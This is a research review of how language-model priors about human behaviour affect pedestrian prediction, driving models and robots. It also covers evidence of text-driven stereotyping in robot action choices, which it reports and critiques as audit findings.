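Telling Gemini how the car's speed was changing raised its AUC from 0.61 to 0.76, the largest improvement from any input. The best description of the car's speed raised GPT-4V's accuracy from 0.62 to 0.72. But people were driving the cars in these videos, and drivers slow down for pedestrians they expect to cross, so a slowing car reflects the driver's own prediction. *Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction* (2024), an earlier review by some of the same researchers, warned of this bias. It found that replacing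 the speeds of slowing cars with constant ones lowered AUC by 12.8% in the cases where people meant to cross.

An automated car has no human driver to learn from in this way. Its own planner sets its speed, so if the car has not begun to slow, the predictor would treat that as evidence that nobody is about to cross.

The same dependence appears in a test of predictions further ahead. A surprised driver needs 2.5 to 3.4 seconds to stop from 30 to 70 km/h, so a correct prediction one second ahead can come too late. In *GLANCE-LT*, Vinkestijn and You (2026) therefore trained Qwen2.5-VL, an openly available vision-language model, to predict crossings two to four seconds ahead.

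They first measured what pedestrians in PIE do four seconds before the event. At that point, 73% of those who went on to cross had their head turned to the road, compared with 37% of those who did not. Crossers were thus about twice as likely to have their head turned. By the rule from the braking example, seeing a turned head raises the probability of crossing from 27%, the share of crossers at that horizon, to 42%. Movement towards the road raises it only to 32%. Both cues are weak evidence, so the prior can still strongly affect the estimate.

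On PIE, the trained vision-language model reached an AUC of 0.78 at a four-second horizon. TrEP, a specialised model that uses only the pedestrian's position in the image and the car's speed, reached 0.83, and a weighted average of the two models' scores reached 0.84. Vinkestijn and You also tested both models on JAAD without training them on it. There the vision-language model did better, with an AUC of 0.63 against TrEP's 0.47, which is below chance, though JAAD has only 59 test cases at that horizon. Another model in that comparison had an accuracy of 0.70 while predicting almost no crossings.

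The prompt listed seven cues for the model to check, including the pedestrian's head and gaze, the traffic light and the car's speed. Vinkestijn and You retrained the model with different cues in the prompt. With speed as the only cue, F1 at four seconds was 0.56, about the same as with all seven (0.55). Removing speed from the seven cut F1 to 0.38. Removing head and gaze did not change F1, even though a turned head was the best behavioural sign in the recordings.

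### Where a gain could come from

A vision-language model could predict pedestrian crossings better for at least three reasons. It may know more about traffic scenes, for example that people cross when the light is red for cars. It may have better image features, which would let it detect that a distant pedestrian has turned their head. Or it may have learned expectations about people, such as what they tend to do after looking twice and stepping back. Only these expectations are a prior about people, and no published crossing study appears to have isolated their effect.

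A researcher could test image features by keeping the same image encoder and replacing the language model with a plain classifier. *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) came fairly close to this test. The study used recordings, from the pedestrian's own viewpoint, of people in virtual reality who shared a space with automated shuttles. From two seconds of video, a model had to predict whether the person would cross or yield within the next second.

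Without training on the task, the best vision-language model was right 63.2% of the time, compared with 56.7% for always answering "yield". A small classifier built on features from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, scored 72.7%. Two vision-language models trained on the task scored 77.7% and 78.9%. Their lead of five or six points over the classifier could come from expectations about people, but it could equally come from better video features, because the encoders differed. No car has the viewpoint used in the test, so the results apply more directly to smart glasses than to driving.

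Vinkestijn and You's results suggest that the scene matters a great deal. At four seconds, a prompt that mentioned only the traffic light did better (AUC 0.77) than one that mentioned only head and gaze (0.72). But they changed only the prompt, so the pedestrian stayed in the picture. One could test scene knowledge by blanking out the pedestrian and measuring how much of the score remains.

Testing a model's expectations about people would need a different comparison. The cleanest would use two models that differ only in whether their training text described human behaviour, then train both identically on crossing videos, but this would take a lot of computing. A less demanding test would use counterfactual pairs in which the street stays the same and only the pedestrian's posture or gaze changes. The gap between the shift in the model's prediction and the shift in real behaviour would measure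 the error in its expectation. The head-turning figures from PIE illustrate the kind of reference data this could use. Li and colleagues included personal details such as age, sex and education in some prompts, but they list no scores for them. Whether such details change how a car yields is a separate question.

*BLUE* (2026) describes a way to switch a driving model's written reasoning on or off without changing its weights. This can show whether writing out the reasoning helps at a given moment, but it does not remove what the model learned about people from text, which remains in the weights. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes a similar distinction between language used in training and language used while driving, and holds that there is not yet proof that language improves driving models' actions.

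### Wording and delay

Scores on the crossing task depend heavily on the prompt's wording. GPT-4V's accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.62 when the prompt also told it to observe the pedestrian's posture, limbs and orientation, and from 0.64 to 0.70 when the prompt described the car's motion in words instead of giving the speed as a number. Words such as "desire" and "tendency" in the prompt made the answers worse. A low score may therefore reflect the prompt as much as the model. An engineer can settle on one good wording before a car is sold, but a wording tuned on Toronto data may not suit another city.

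Delay is harder to fix. In Li and colleagues' tests, most one-word answers took between 0.1 and 0.7 seconds. When asked to reason step by step, Qwen2.5-VL took 2.3 to 3.8 seconds to predict what would happen in the next second. At 50 km/h, a car travels 53 metres in 3.8 seconds. The reasoning also lowered accuracy from 63.2% to between 56.8% and 59.4%, and the longer version made the model more likely to answer "yield". Li and colleagues suggest that writing out its reasoning makes a model rely more on expectations from language and less on the video. They did not test this, but if they are right, it would be a direct case of a text prior displacing evidence.

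Driving models also have a latency problem. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) identifies written reasoning as the main bottleneck in Nvidia's Alpamayo, followed by generating the path.

### From recognising a pedestrian to braking

A correct label is useful only if the car acts on it. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) erased pedestrians from real camera frames and measured how the planned path changed. They tested three vision-language-action models and three planners without a language model. In 787 cases, the path planned from the edited frames came within a metre of where the pedestrian would be. Putting the pedestrian back produced real avoidance in 15 of those cases (1.9%).

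Yang and colleagues also scored how much safer the plan became when the pedestrian was visible, on a scale from −1 to 1. Human drivers scored 0.57, planners without a language model scored 0.03 to 0.10, and vision-language-action models scored 0.00 to 0.02. There is no sign that the language model helps, but three models of each kind are too few to conclude that it lowers the score, especially since they differ in many other ways.

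*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) did the reverse and inserted pedestrians into real scenes, at points the car would reach within two seconds. Alpamayo 1.5 reacted most. With a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, seeing the person raised its share of safe plans by 36 percentage points, but 62% of its plans were still unsafe. Its successor, Alpamayo 2, gained 16 points. Two other vision-language-action models, AutoVLA and ReCogDrive, gained less than one point.

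For most inserted pedestrians, Alpamayo's written reasoning mentioned the person and called for slowing or stopping, but its planned path usually didn't slow the vehicle enough. Even when Theodoridis and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an instruction to stop immediately, both versions collided in most cases.

In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) traced the fault in Alpamayo 1.5 using stopped vehicles and other obstacles. A simple classifier could detect the obstacle from the model's internal activations almost perfectly, but the planned distance followed the car's recent speed. Removing the speed history changed that distance roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras, and swapping the written reasoning had the smallest effect. In closed-loop simulation, Alpamayo hit a stopped car in 13 of the 24 scenes that required braking. Models that predict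 pedestrian crossings also rely on the car's recent speed.

The missing skill was fairly easy to teach. Theodoridis and colleagues retrained only the part of ReCogDrive that outputs the path, for 276 update steps, on scenes with obstacles inserted. The average gain from seeing an obstacle rose from 0.5 to 41.4 percentage points, and the model also braked for animals, which were not in that training data. The vision-language part stayed frozen, so its output must already have carried the information that something was in the way. Ordinary driving data rarely shows hard braking, and more training on it may even do harm. Across ReCogDrive's original training stages, its score on a standard driving benchmark rose from 84.1 to 90.8, while its gain from seeing a standing pedestrian, measured at low speed, fell from 5.0 points to 0.6.

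### Pedestrians behind parked vehicles

A vehicle most needs a prior about people when nobody is visible yet. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) built scenes in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a vehicle. A careful driver slows down before reaching the vehicle. Warnings about children running out between parked cars are so common that any large collection of text must contain them, yet AutoVLA slowed as required in only 10% of cases and ReCogDrive in 30%.

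Luo and colleagues then trained both models and LAW, a planner without a language model, on examples from a rule-based driver that does slow down. An open-loop phase taught the models to plan a path from fixed points in a scene, and a closed-loop phase followed. The table shows how often each model hit the pedestrian or got past safely in closed-loop simulation.

| Model | Outcome | Before training | After open-loop training | After closed-loop training |
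|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Hit the pedestrian | 36% | 75% | 12% |
| AutoVLA | Passed safely | 60% | 23% | 79% |
| ReCogDrive | Hit the pedestrian | 44% | 10% | 5% |
| ReCogDrive | Passed safely | 15% | 43% | 86% |
| LAW (no language model) | Hit the pedestrian | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| LAW (no language model) | Passed safely | 0% | 23% | 42% |

LAW hit nobody at first because it barely moved. Open-loop training raised AutoVLA's share of collision-free plans from 26% to 58% but doubled its collisions when it controlled the vehicle. The crossing task measures only performance on fixed clips, so a better score on it can accompany worse driving. After training, both vision-language-action models finished well ahead of LAW. In the open-loop tests, most of their improvement came from slowing before the parked vehicle, and their braking once the pedestrian appeared stayed weak. They had learned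 to expect hidden pedestrians from about 2,100 constructed scenes, and if they already had that expectation from text, it had not carried over to their braking.

Luo and colleagues also had ReCogDrive control a real car's speed on a closed track, with a dummy as the pedestrian. The original model passed the dummy safely in one of five trials, and the open-loop version did so in four. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five. The closed-loop version, which did best in simulation, passed safely in two. No version brought the car to a complete stop.

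## Where does text give a wrong picture of how people behave?

Text contains many warnings about pedestrians stepping out from behind parked vehicles, yet driving models that had learned from text rarely slowed down for that risk. Giving expectations learned from text more influence over braking would help only if they are accurate. Text tends to make people look more rational and more alike than they are, and it leaves out most of the detail of how they move.

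### What people write down

People seldom write down what everybody already knows. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) calls this *reporting bias* and found that writers mention an object's colour less often when the object has only one typical colour. Newspapers also favour unusual events. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) gives the example of plane crashes, which news reports mention far more than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may be more common.

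Pedestrians probably get the same treatment. Nobody writes about the woman who waited for a gap and crossed, but a man who runs into traffic may make the local news. The distortion depends on how much likelier one event is to be worth a sentence than the other:

$$\text{odds in text} = \text{odds in the world} \times \frac{r_{\text{runs}}}{r_{\text{waits}}}$$

Here each $r$ is the share of such cases that someone writes about. Suppose that 1 pedestrian in 200 runs into traffic and that writers are 50 times as likely to mention a runner as anyone else. Runners then make up about 20% of the pedestrians in the text. A car that used this figure as its prior would repeatedly brake for people who were going to stay on the kerb. This is an inference, since no published experiment appears to have compared a driving model's expectations with both how text describes pedestrians and how they behave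 on the street.

A language model does not necessarily reproduce the frequencies in its training text. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, tested large models on the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large ones overcome some of the reporting bias. But colour is an easier case than pedestrian behaviour, because many texts state that bananas are yellow and very few state how often pedestrians look before stepping off a kerb.

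Other kinds of text make people look more careful or rational than they are. Highway codes and school lessons describe what people ought to do. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* that editing also removes logical errors and mistakes from books, news articles and blog posts before a model trains on them. Since accident reports make pedestrians look reckless and advice makes them look careful, an engineer can't tell in advance which way a model's prior will be wrong.

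Text rarely includes some of the details a car needs. A novelist may write that a woman hesitated at the kerb, but not that she paused for 0.6 seconds with one foot over the edge. People who learn about something only from descriptions have the same problem. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), blind people's beliefs about the colours of animals reflect the gaps in what sighted people write. A robot that relies on a text prior may therefore be unable to interpret a half-step, and may keep moving when a person would have slowed. In the Toronto crossing tests, a prompt without head and gaze information worked as well as one with it, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

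What text records also depends on who writes it. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, note that 37% of the world's population has never used the internet and that some cultures rely more on speech than on writing. In a city where pedestrians walk steadily through slow traffic and expect drivers to steer round them, a car that predicts their behavior from text written elsewhere might wait for them to stop, or brake when they expect it to keep moving. This is also an inference.

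### Expecting people to be rational

Liu, Geng and colleagues measured how well language models predict people's recorded decisions. They used a dataset of 13,006 problems in which at least 15 people chose between two gambles, and kept the 9,831 in which participants saw all the probabilities and got feedback. A typical problem offers $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. The *expected value* of a gamble is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, so both options here have an expected value of $5. When the expected values differ, a gambler who is purely rational in the sense of maximizing expected value picks the option with the higher one.

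The table shows how closely the models' predictions of people's choices correlated with the real choices and with expected value when the models reasoned step by step. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with highest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
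| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| People themselves | n/a | 0.48 |

The two GPT-4 models predicted that people would make almost perfectly rational choices. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices, the predicted choices were less rational and closer to those the human participants had made.

Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with people's choices only from 0.60 to 0.64, while its correlation with expected value rose from 0.41 to 0.93. Its mean squared error against the human choices also rose, from 0.137 to 0.160, partly because the model gave the same answer every time when it reasoned, which amounts to predicting that everyone will choose alike. This is an extreme case of the overly narrow predictions that Zhang and Soh found for household robots.

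In the second experiment, the models instead inferred preferences from choices. They saw 47 choices between groups of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked one particular sweet. For example, picking it over two others together is stronger evidence than picking it when nothing else is on offer. GPT-4o's ranking correlated 0.97 with people's ranking. People's ranking correlated 0.98 with a model that assumes rational choosers, which means that people also treat others as more rational than they are.

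The error is hard to catch. An engineer who reads a car's predictions about pedestrians will tend to find them sensible, because the engineer makes the same assumption, and only recordings of real behaviour would expose the error. Liu and colleagues did not test whether people would have predicted the gambles any better than the models did.

The noisily rational formula, in which an action's probability is proportional to $e^{\beta U}$, shows what such an error could do to a car. Suppose that waiting is worth one unit more to a pedestrian than crossing. The probability of crossing is then

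$$P(\text{cross}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta}}$$

With β = 1, the probability that the pedestrian will cross is 0.27. A model that overestimates people's rationality and uses β = 3 gets 0.05. To raise the probability to 0.5, a car needs a cue that is $e^{\beta}$ times as likely if the pedestrian is about to cross as if they are not. This ratio is 2.7 for a car that uses β = 1 and 20 for a car that uses β = 3. If the pedestrian turns towards the road, a cue with a ratio of four, only the first car brakes. The second car doesn't brake because its model still predicts that the pedestrian will do the sensible thing and wait.

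No experiment has shown a car making this mistake for this reason. The gambles were abstract, and the participants had time to read them, while a pedestrian may decide in a second. The error could also make the car brake unnecessarily. If there is a wide gap in the traffic, crossing is the sensible choice, so the car would predict that the person will cross and brake for someone who is standing there reading a message.

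### The models' own choices

A model's own decisions look more human in some tests. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models 16 classic psychology questions, 100 times each. The paper appeared in January 2026, but its models are from the same generation as those of Liu and colleagues. Six questions concern preferences, such as how people feel about gains and losses, and the other ten concern beliefs, such as whether people take base rates into account.

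Larger and newer models gave more human-like answers to the six questions about preferences. Claude 2 mostly answered as people do on one of them, and Claude 3 Opus did on four. On the ten questions about beliefs, the answers became more rational. Gemini 1.0 Pro got two right, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback explains the first trend, and that more data and computing power explain the second.

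The result on preferences is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o followed expected value closely (0.90) even when it chose for itself. One possible explanation is that textbooks print the classic questions along with the answer most people give, so a model could reproduce the human answer without sharing the preference.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave newly written gambles to 20 models and 360 people. The choices of the reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of a program that always maximises the expected payoff. For people, the correlation was only 0.14, probably because the gambles were of a kind that brings out human departures from that rule. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched people most closely, with a correlation of 0.42. Comparisons between related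 open models suggested that models follow the expected-payoff rule mainly because of training in mathematical reasoning. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) also finds that newer models are more neutral towards risk, perhaps because they have become better at applying the rule.

A model could choose rationally and still predict that people won't. Models tested in 2024 did not do this, and the newer studies tested only the models' own choices. *Rationality Check!* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used questionnaires, tests and games, and found models highly rational overall, especially the larger ones. If a model does predict that people will choose as it would, it might predict that factory workers will keep clear of a robot's arm because that is the sensible thing to do. A robot relying on that prediction might then plan a fast movement through a space that someone reaches into to save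 a few seconds. This is also an inference, as none of these studies involved a robot.

### Knowing what someone else can see

A robot also has to estimate what a person knows, including whether they have noticed the robot. Psychologists call the ability to reason about other people's beliefs *theory of mind*. In the usual test, someone in a story puts an object away and leaves, and another person moves it. The test-taker must say where the first person will look for it, and the correct answer is the old place.

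*Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 could judge how a robot's behaviour would look to a person watching it, using 20 situations written for the study. In one, the robot can take a block to a place on its left or its right. It picks up the block and steps left, and the question is whether the observer could now tell where it is going. One hundred participants answered the same questions, 20 for each of five settings. GPT-4's answers were statistically indistinguishable from theirs, but 20 situations are too few to detect moderate differences.

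Verma and colleagues then added a sentence stating that the observer could not see the robot, and offered "can't say" as another option. This was now the correct answer in all 20 situations, but GPT-4 chose it in only one. An irrelevant detail about a label on the robot also lowered its scores. In a third test, GPT-4 switched between yes and no when asked the same question ten times, but this is weak evidence because Verma and colleagues had set the randomness of its output to the maximum.

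There is less human data to compare against for these additions than for the plain questions. Twenty new participants watched a video of one situation, with the robot blurred beyond recognition, and 75% chose "can't say". A version of GPT-4 with image input wrote that it could not see the robot acting, but still got the question wrong.

In a hospital corridor, a robot with this fault might veer left early to show a nurse which side it will pass on, then proceed as if the nurse had understood, even if the nurse was facing away. This example is hypothetical, because Verma and colleagues did not have a robot act on GPT-4's answers.

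Newer models pass most tests of this kind. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 was almost perfect on stories about a moved object, while GPT-4o was not. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn wrote new versions of seven alterations, and GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini handled most of them well.

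Nearly all the models failed two altered versions of the false belief task. In the first, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is out. Adu will see the flower on returning because it is in plain view, but Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. No model scored any points on this version. In the second, the container was transparent, and only GPT-5 got partial credit. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models failed the second version because a model that learned only from language has never seen a transparent bag. That can't be the full explanation, since GPT-5 also takes images. De Haan and colleagues used only two questions per alteration, and stronger models have come out since.

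The direction of the error affects how dangerous it is in a robot. GPT-4 assumed people could see things they could not, which could lead a robot to count on a person who was unaware of the robot. The newer models failed to recognize that a person could see something in plain view. A robot with that fault might approach a glass door slowly because it assumed the visitor on the other side had not noticed the robot, which wastes time but is unlikely to hurt anyone. Both consequences are inferences, and nobody appears to have repeated the robot test with current models.

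A model may also answer correctly about what people believe without acting on that answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models do not always act in line with their own predictions about others. Similarly, the driving model Alpamayo described a pedestrian and called for braking, but planned a path on which the car hardly slowed.

### Flattened groups

A model can get the average person right and still be wrong about most individuals. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson compared answers from 3,200 people in the United States with answers from four 2023 models. The models were told to answer as a member of one of 16 groups, defined by race, gender, age or disability. The questions were open-ended, such as what it is like to be a woman in American society. For nearly every group and measure, the models' answers varied less than people's. When the researchers sorted the answers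 into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 typically covered only three. Making the output more random did not close the gap before the text became nonsense.

The answers also often resembled what outsiders write about a group more than what its members write about themselves. This was clearest for White people, non-binary people and people with impaired vision. When answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border. The proposed explanation is that writers rarely state which group they belong to, so a phrase such as "a blind man" appears mostly in writing by sighted people.

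Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson attribute the lack of variety to the training objective, *cross-entropy*, which they argue rewards the likeliest text. This part of their argument is weaker. If people give answer $z$ with probability $p(z)$ and the model with probability $q(z)$, the objective is to minimise

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_z p(z)\log q(z)$$

which is lowest when $q$ equals $p$. If 70% of a group prefers one of two answers, a model that gives it 70% of the time has a loss of 0.61, and one that gives it 95% of the time has a loss of 0.93. The objective therefore penalises flattening. Later training that steers a model towards answers people approve of is a more likely cause, and the study itself suspects this for the two GPT models, which were especially flat.

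Newer models still have this problem, whatever its cause. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) repeated nine experiments from operations management and found that models often reproduced the direction of an effect but not the spread of the responses. *SimBench* (2025) found that models simulated religious and ideological groups least well. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (November 2026) reported that, in one experiment, three leading models gave answers that did not vary within each condition.

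If a car's predictions understate how much people vary, the car could allow some pedestrians too little time. Suppose its software predicts that every older pedestrian walks at 1 metre per second, and so crosses a 10-metre road in 10 seconds. Someone who walks at 0.7 metres per second needs about 14, and is still in the road when the software predicts it will be empty. Tracking would reveal the slower pace once the person was moving, so the error would matter most for decisions made before then. No study has traced such an error from text to a vehicle. Separate experiments have tested whether a group label changes a robot's actions.

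### Training on what people did

The strongest reply to all this is that engineers can train a language model further on records of behaviour. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3.1 70B and called the result Centaur. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, with more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people, and trained the model only on the words that recorded a participant's response. They added parameters equal to 0.15% of the original model's, and training took about five days on one graphics processor.

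Binz and colleagues report the average negative log-likelihood $L$ of people's responses, so $e^{-L}$ is the typical probability that a model assigned to the response a person gave.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Purpose-built psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
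| Familiar task with a third option added | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a topic absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | none available |

Centaur kept its lead when researchers replaced the spaceships in one task with magic carpets, and when they added a third option to a two-option task. It also did better than the original Llama on logical reasoning, but the low probabilities there show that much of people's behavior remained unpredictable. In one learning task, its simulated participants varied in strategy much as real ones do. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur with the same cross-entropy objective, which is further evidence that the objective alone does not erase the differences between people.

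People take longer over choices that are harder to predict, and Centaur's uncertainty explained 87% of the variation in their response times, compared with 75% for Llama's. But these were responses in psychology experiments. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether predicting people's choices shows that a model works as the mind does. This doesn't matter to an engineer as long as the predictions hold, but a model that predicts correctly for the wrong reasons is more likely to fail in new situations.

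A more recent model, Chiron, supports the case for behavioural data. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* describes how it was trained on 63 social science studies and tested on 15 others. Its error in reproducing the distribution of people's answers was 0.076, compared with 0.125 to 0.164 for competing models. The leading general-purpose models exaggerated experimental effects more than the smaller model Chiron was built from, so waiting for stronger models may not solve the problem.

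Centaur only works on experiments that can be described in words. A pedestrian's speed, gaze and distance from a moving car are hard to describe this way, and none of these tests shows that Centaur's gains would carry over to a street. The nearest equivalent in traffic is the vision-language model that Vinkestijn and You trained on recorded crossings. Even with that training, it did worse on the Toronto recordings than a simpler specialised predictor.

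## Do robots treat people differently by group?

Records of real behaviour can correct a model's general assumptions about people, but a robot may still treat two people differently because of their group. A 2022 study showed this in a simulated robot, using photographs of faces. In 2024, an audit of language models found that a single word such as "Muslim" or "autistic" could change the action a robot would choose. The audited models are old and no robot carried out the actions, but newer models still produce stereotypes in their writing.

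### Faces on blocks

*Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (Hundt, Agnew and colleagues, 2022) tested a published method for controlling a robot arm with written commands. The method uses CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to find the object a command describes. In simulation, the arm faced two blocks, each carrying a passport-style photo of a different person, and received commands such as "pack the doctor block in the brown box". The photos came from a set of 597 people who had stated their own race and sex. The 62 commands covered race, gender, jobs, religions, insults, colours and words such as "criminal", and the simulation ran about 1.3 million times.

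The robot put blocks with men's faces in the box in 50% of runs and blocks with women's faces in 40%. It put White faces in the box in 50% of runs and Asian, Latino and Black faces less often. It put Black women's faces in the box less often than Black men's or White women's.

These averages mix compliments with insults, so they do not show a stereotype by themselves. A robot that placed women's faces less often whatever the command might be worse at recognising women rather than stereotyping them. The results for individual commands are better evidence. According to Azeem and colleagues' summary, the robot chose women as "doctors" significantly less often than it chose men, and identified Black people as "human" less often than people of other races.

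A photo of a face doesn't show whether someone is a doctor or a criminal, so Hundt and colleagues argue that the robot should refuse commands to pick out either. By their measure, a robot with its emergency stop pressed did better than the working one. They also count any statistically significant difference between groups as a malignant stereotype. That is a strict standard for an experiment with 1.3 million trials, where even tiny differences reach significance, but a gap of ten percentage points is not tiny. The robot also treated groups differently when the command didn't mention race or gender, choosing women less often when told to pick a "doctor".

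### From a description to an action

Packing photographs into a box is unlike most of what robots do around people. In an audit that first appeared in 2024 and was published in a journal in 2025, Azeem and colleagues tested decisions that roboticists had already proposed basing on personal characteristics. One earlier project set a robot's distance from people according to their assumed culture, and another considered age and ethnicity when planning drone rescues.

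The audit uses only the language model's half of SayCan's rule and assumes that the robot can carry out every option equally well. One prompt lists three distances at which the robot can stand (close, moderate or far), then begins a sentence about the distance an autistic person would prefer and stops just before the answer. A program reads the probability that the model assigns to each option as the continuation, and the robot takes the most likely one. A second prompt replaces "an autistic person" with "a German person" and is otherwise identical, so the two form a counterfactual pair. Each prompt needs only one run because the program reads the probabilities directly.

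Azeem and colleagues tried about 80 descriptions of people, covering gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability and age. They used text-davinci-003, the version of GPT-3.5 that Zhang and Soh had also tested, and Mistral 7B, a small open model. The table lists the descriptions for which each model leaned towards an unfavourable answer. In another prompt, not in the table, the researchers asked how clean the owner of a house would want it.

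| Decision | Unfavourable answer | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance the person prefers | Far | Autistic | Atheist, Jewish |
| Trust in a partner for factory work | Low | Gypsy, blind, mute, paralysed | Black, Brown, African American, nonspeaking, mute, man, adult and ten nationalities |
| Robot's facial expression | Sadness, fear or disgust | Palestinian, blind, mute, paralysed, amputee | Iraqi, Christian, Muslim, Jewish, Arab, paralysed, old, elderly |
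| Security risk | High | Iraqi | 17 descriptions, including Palestinian, Muslim, Black, Romani and deaf |
| State of the person's office | Dirty | Gypsy, ADHD, child, teenager, young | Black |
| Rescue priority | Low | White, atheist, "normal", able-bodied, cisgender man, cisgender woman | 12 descriptions, including White, American, Kenyan, woman, man and able-bodied |

In the security results, Mistral 7B put the probability of a high risk at about 0.4 on average, but at least 0.7 for Palestinian, Muslim and Middle-Eastern people. Going from 0.4 to 0.7 multiplies the odds by 3.5, from 0.67 to 2.33. In the braking example, seeing the pedestrian turn towards the road multiplied the odds by four. The single-word group label therefore had nearly as much influence as that movement, although it gives no information about what the person is doing. If a patrol robot called the police on this basis,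 the person could be physically harmed.

Some of the other results depend on very small differences in probability. Mistral 7B gave low trust a probability of about 0.35 for almost everyone, compared with 0.33 for an even split between three options. If one person gets 0.35 for low, 0.34 for medium and 0.31 for high, and another gets 0.34, 0.35 and 0.31, the robot gives the first person low trust and the second medium trust, even though their probabilities differ by at most one percentage point. Most of that gap in treatment comes from the rule of picking the most likely option. An engineer could avoid it by using the probabilities directly or by falling back on a default when they are close.

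GPT-3.5, by contrast, gave most unfavourable answers a probability near zero, but the exceptions were very high, with at least 0.8 for a dirty office in each of the five cases in the table. A robot would need strong sensor evidence to overturn a prior that high.

Azeem and colleagues also measured how evenly the unfavourable answers fell across groups. For each task, they calculated each description's share of the unfavourable answers and compared these shares with an even spread. A score of 100% means that the shares were equal. GPT-3.5 scored 20% or less in several cases, such as security risk by nationality, while Mistral 7B never scored below 61%. The measure ignores how often unfavourable answers occur, so these scores don't make Mistral 7B the safer model. If the probability of an unfavourable answer is 0.001 for one group and 0.00001 for another, the first group receives 99% of the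 unfavourable answers, even though both groups almost never get one. Mistral 7B's unfavourable answers were more evenly spread partly because it gave so many.

### Two words for the same people

"Gypsy" and "Romani" refer to the same people, but many Romani people regard "Gypsy" as a slur. In the office-cleaning task, "Gypsy" made a prediction of a dirty room much more likely, but "Romani" did not. When GPT-3.5 had to choose which of two hotel guests to help with their luggage, it preferred "Romani" guests to White guests, and White guests to "Gypsy" guests. It also preferred "Black" guests to White guests, and White guests to "African-American" guests.

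"Gypsy" and "Romani" produced different answers even though they refer to the same group, which is some of the best evidence in the audit that the differences come from text. A label may carry real information about people, for example if teenagers' rooms tend to be untidy, but that can't explain different answers for two names for the same group. Azeem and colleagues suggest that the model learned the bad associations of "Gypsy" from how people use the word, though they did not trace the cause. Mistral 7B did not show this split and rated both "Gypsy" and "Romani" people a high security risk.

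Combining labels made the answers even harder to predict. Mistral 7B put the probability that a White autistic man had a dirty office at about 0.2, and the probability for a Black autistic man at about 0.5. GPT-3.5 predicted a dirty office for a White man with ADHD but not for a Black man with ADHD. An engineer who checked race and disability separately would miss both results.

### Who gets rescued first

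The rescue results mostly disfavor socially dominant groups. GPT-3.5 gave low priority to White, able-bodied and cisgender people, and Mistral 7B did much the same, with exceptions such as Kenyan and Buddhist people. Azeem and colleagues regard this as mostly positive, because disasters hit non-White, disabled and transgender people harder. They add that giving anyone low priority when medium was available could show a lack of care.

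But a rescue robot needs to know who is bleeding or trapped, and it can't learn either from the word "White". If the robot reached a man under a collapsed wall later because he was described as able-bodied, a stereotyped prediction would have harmed him too. Disability is a harder case, since someone who uses a wheelchair may need help to leave a building, and a designer might have good reason to let the robot take that into account.

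### Choosing between two people

In seven further tasks, the model had to choose which of two people to help or to ask for help. Azeem and colleagues ran each prompt twice, swapping the order of the people the second time, and averaged the results, because a model may be more likely to choose whoever comes first.

GPT-3.5 almost always chose a nondisabled person over a disabled person to carry a heavy box, with an average probability gap of 0.98. The type of disability mattered little, so the model passed over even deaf people, whose disability doesn't affect lifting. It also favored nondisabled people for cooking dinner, by 0.67. In the hotel task, it favored helping disabled guests, by 0.97, which is easier to defend.

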